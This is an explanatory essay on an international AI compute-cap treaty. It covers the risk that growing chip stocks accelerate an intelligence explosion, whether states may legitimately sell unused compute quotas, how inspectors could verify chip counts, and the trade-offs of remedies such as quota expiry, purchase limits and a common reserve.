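Chips that a state installs under an agreement are still there if the agreement collapses. This is Tom Davidson's main objection, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, to Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to slow down AI. Under the plan, governments pause software progress from about 2030, while total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares the chips to dry wood piled up inside a city with a fire at its gates. The fire represents an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster.

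Davidson uses the plan's estimate that ten times as much compute would make such an explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it 25 times faster in 2033, and the second hundredfold increase would bring the speedup to about 600 times in 2040, when a year's progress could take about a day.

By the same formula, a leader that went from 40 units to 65 could run an explosion about 1.4 times as fast, in eight and a half months instead of a year. So the growth of the cap matters far more for speed than the sale of unused quotas. The sale has more effect on who would win a race than on speed, because the leader's explosion would run about 1.7 times as fast as the rival's, up from 1.2 times without the purchase.

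Davidson also worries that more and more countries and companies would have enough compute to start an explosion. Sales to a leader could reduce that danger if the sellers would otherwise have built large data centres of their own, though the sales would also make the leader stronger.

#### Replies

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review of the plan, questions whether speed is a major cause of the risk. It suggests that the danger will depend more on how much people know about controlling AI when the explosion starts, and a pause gives them time to learn. People and AI systems would also have some influence over the speed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that some steps take a fixed time, so extra chips would not speed up an experiment that needs a week. This is a good reason to doubt the 600-fold figure, but a buyer still gains an advantage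 over its rival.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, accepts much of the criticism. It says the growing stock of chips could easily leave the world in more danger than no slowdown at all if the deal broke down without preparation. The case for building the chips anyway is that they let developers use safer but less efficient methods, and that inspectors can guard chips more easily than they can keep algorithms secret.

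Plan A provides for the mutual destruction of new data centres if the deal fails. Each country would keep only some chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal. Davidson puts the shares at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. If the destruction worked, it would also eliminate any compute a state had built with purchased quota. Purchases would then matter only while the deal lasted, but they could matter a great deal during that time. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of world compute, China 20% and all others 45%, so China could match the United States by buying a third of the others' share.

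Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the destruction. A government that caught its rival cheating would have to choose between wrecking both economies and joining the race, and a delay of a few days could be fatal. A reader of Forethought's newsletter replied that good enough verification would solve most of these problems.

Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments first freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. He admits that software leaks more easily and that this path may produce AI systems whose reasoning is harder to follow. He leans this way because governments can add chips later, whereas removing them means destroying valuable data centres. The same reasoning favours caution with unused quotas. Governments can release 25 idle units at any time, but once the leader has built data centres to use them, it will be very reluctant to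 shut those data centres down.

### Whether sales would be legitimate

A quota would be the first thing most countries owned that AI companies badly wanted. Christoph describes much of the world as a "price taker" in AI, dependent on a few places for chips and cloud services. These countries would have a right to the income from their quotas, unlike aid, which depends on a donor's goodwill.

The income would also give a state a reason to stay in the treaty and defend it, because a state that rents out its quota every year would lose the rent if the treaty collapsed. Kyoto shows that this incentive works only if there are buyers. Russia earned little from its AAUs and refused a second emissions target.

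In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A for assuming that worldwide participation would be easy. He says it treats Canada and Mongolia, the proposed hosts, as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. A right to sell or withhold quota would give such states some bargaining power.

The main objection is that a leading state would be buying an exemption from a safety rule. European officials said in the 1990s that rich countries should not buy their way out of Kyoto, and the complaint applies more strongly to compute. If governments cap compute because a large concentration of it is dangerous, the state most able to create that danger is also the one most able to pay for extra quota. States outside the sale would share the risk without receiving any of the money.

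A leading country that buys compute could also gain more say in how everyone may use it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a dispute in 2031 over a Chinese company's training method reaches the two presidents, who settle it with bargaining and threats. If questions of safety are settled this way, extra compute strengthens the buyer's bargaining position.

Governments might also come to depend on the income. Plan A would pass permit revenue to citizens, with a dividend of $45,000 in 2032. Growiec and colleagues point out that such a scheme spreads the proceeds widely but lets a few owners keep the chips and robots. A sale between states would likewise give the sellers money and leave the machines with the buyer.

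Sellers who depend on the income would not always want a looser cap. Suppose new evidence persuades governments to cut every quota by 40%. The other states would then have 18 units, use 5 and sell 13 instead of 25. Their income would fall unless the price nearly doubled, and scarcity could well raise it that much. But a complete halt to AI development would end the income, so sellers would probably resist a halt much more than a cut.

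These arguments count against only some sales. Selling to many small buyers, or in a way both leaders accept, would bring poorer states money without giving anyone a decisive lead. Selling the whole surplus to one leader is much harder to defend, even at a good price.

### What inspectors could enforce

Any rule on sales requires an accurate count of how much compute each party has. Existing rules do not provide one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that they rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

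Inspectors could count chips sooner than they could measure what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most of the more technical methods need years of research.

A quota in arithmetic operations would depend on records of use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of how much compute each cloud customer receives, with this formula:

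operations = peak operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds in use × number of chips

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of capacity for 30 days perform about 10²⁴ operations. If the company logged 20% instead, its reported total would be half the true one, and an auditor would need billing records or direct measurements to notice. A quota on the number of chips avoids this problem but doesn't account for how much the chips are used.

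Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine which controls would withstand cheating. They expect controls on new chips to work because only a few companies make the essential parts. They also expect controls at declared sites to work because inspectors could, if necessary, have a whole building's electricity cut off. That would make it technically possible to enforce the end of a quota lease, but they do not assess whether a leading state would allow it.

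Hidden data centres are the weak point in verification. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 or more H100s by its cooling equipment, but one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If a state actively hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on how states use their chips are limited by the share of chips they cover.

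Even so, a hidden site would add little compute compared with an open purchase of unused quota. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If these were the 75 units in use in the example, the 25 unused units would equal 6.7 million chips, or 67 times the largest site in their range. Under a treaty with excellent inspections and no limit on sales, inspectors would catch most cheating, but legal purchases could still change the balance of power completely.

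### Remedies and their cost in participation

The table applies several rules to the same cap. Except where a rule says otherwise, the leader is the only buyer.

| Rule | World total in use | Leader | Rival | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 65 | 30 | 25 |
| Quotas equal to actual use | 75 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Unused units expire every year | 100 | 65 | 30 | 25 |
| Leader and rival may each buy up to 10% of their own quota | 82 | 44 | 33 | 7 |
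| Buyer must retire half of what it buys | 87.5 | 52.5 | 30 | 25 |
| Common reserve buys everything and keeps it idle | 75 | 40 | 30 | 25 |

**Quotas based on actual use**, similar to Kyoto's Article 3.7ter and the EU's recalculated limits, leave no surplus to sell. This rule would reduce participation the most, because states with few data centres would get neither income nor room to grow. Three former Soviet states threatened to leave Kyoto over Article 3.7ter.

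The leaders could pay such states to join instead of giving them spare quota. This would secure the same participation without loosening the cap. But the payments would appear in the leaders' budgets every year, while spare quota seems free when governments sign the agreement.

The United States and China would also disagree about the formula for setting quotas. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the United States would reject robot quotas based on existing numbers, because China has more robots, and that a per-person limit would reduce China's lead. The two countries' positions would be reversed for compute. A treaty covering both robots and compute might let each side concede on one of them.

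**Expiry** reduces participation only slightly, but it encourages sales because states cannot save their units. It also prevents hoarding. Without expiry, if the other states saved 25 units a year for four years, they would have 100, enough to double the permitted total in the fifth year.

**Limits on purchases** directly address concentration. Under the Doha limit of 2%, the leader could buy only 0.8 units. Even under a 10% limit, the sellers could sell only 7 of their 25 units, and competition for those sales would lower the price. Poorer states would bear most of the cost, and some might not join.

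A rule that kept the leaders' purchases in proportion to their quotas would be better for sellers. The leader could buy 14.3 units and the rival 10.7, so the whole surplus would be sold and the ratio between them would stay the same. World use would still reach 100, and either leader could block sales by refusing to buy its share. Under any such limit, inspectors would have to count the compute that a leader's companies operate abroad. Otherwise, those companies could run compute in countries with unused quotas instead of the leader buying the quotas.

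**Retiring part of each purchase** would reduce total use and concentration. Unlike the European cancellations of 2015, retirement would have to happen at the time of sale, while the units still had value. A buyer that had to retire half of its purchase could use only half the compute it bought, so it would offer about half as much per unit. Sellers could lose up to half their income, though greater scarcity would offset some of the loss.

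**Public contracts** would make a sale like Slovakia's to Interblue harder to hide, though they would not change any figure in the table. Inspectors would need to know the buyer and the quantity in any case. Governments should also publish prices and options to buy more, which the EU's rules did not require Germany and Hungary to do. The burden falls on small states that depend on one leader and fear the other, because a public sale exposes them to pressure from both.

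**Earmarked revenue** offset little of the AAU sales under Kyoto. With compute, the money could fund inspections, which address the harm a sale causes. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 31.8, a gain far larger than the loss from a purchase by the rival. For that, the sellers' revenue would have to cover half of what the two leaders would otherwise spend on monitoring each other. Poor states might object to paying for the leaders' security with money they had expected to spend at home.

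**Sale only to a common reserve** would pay the sellers without making them choose between the leader and the rival, and would keep the units away from both. Kyoto never had such a buyer, since the Doha reserve held only each country's own old AAUs. To buy 25 units a year, the reserve would need to charge a fee of one third of a unit's price on each of the 75 units in use. The leader and the rival would pay 93% of the fees and get no extra compute. They might accept this because neither would have to fear that the other was buying up the surplus.

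The reserve could lend some units for safety research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a very good future at 95% under a well-run Plan A but 50% under a strict compute cap with no exception for safety work. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that leaving every spare unit idle is risky too.

Much would depend on who could release the units. If votes followed bargaining power, the leaders might obtain the units anyway. If every release needed the consent of both leaders and a majority of the sellers, the units would go unused whenever governments disagreed.
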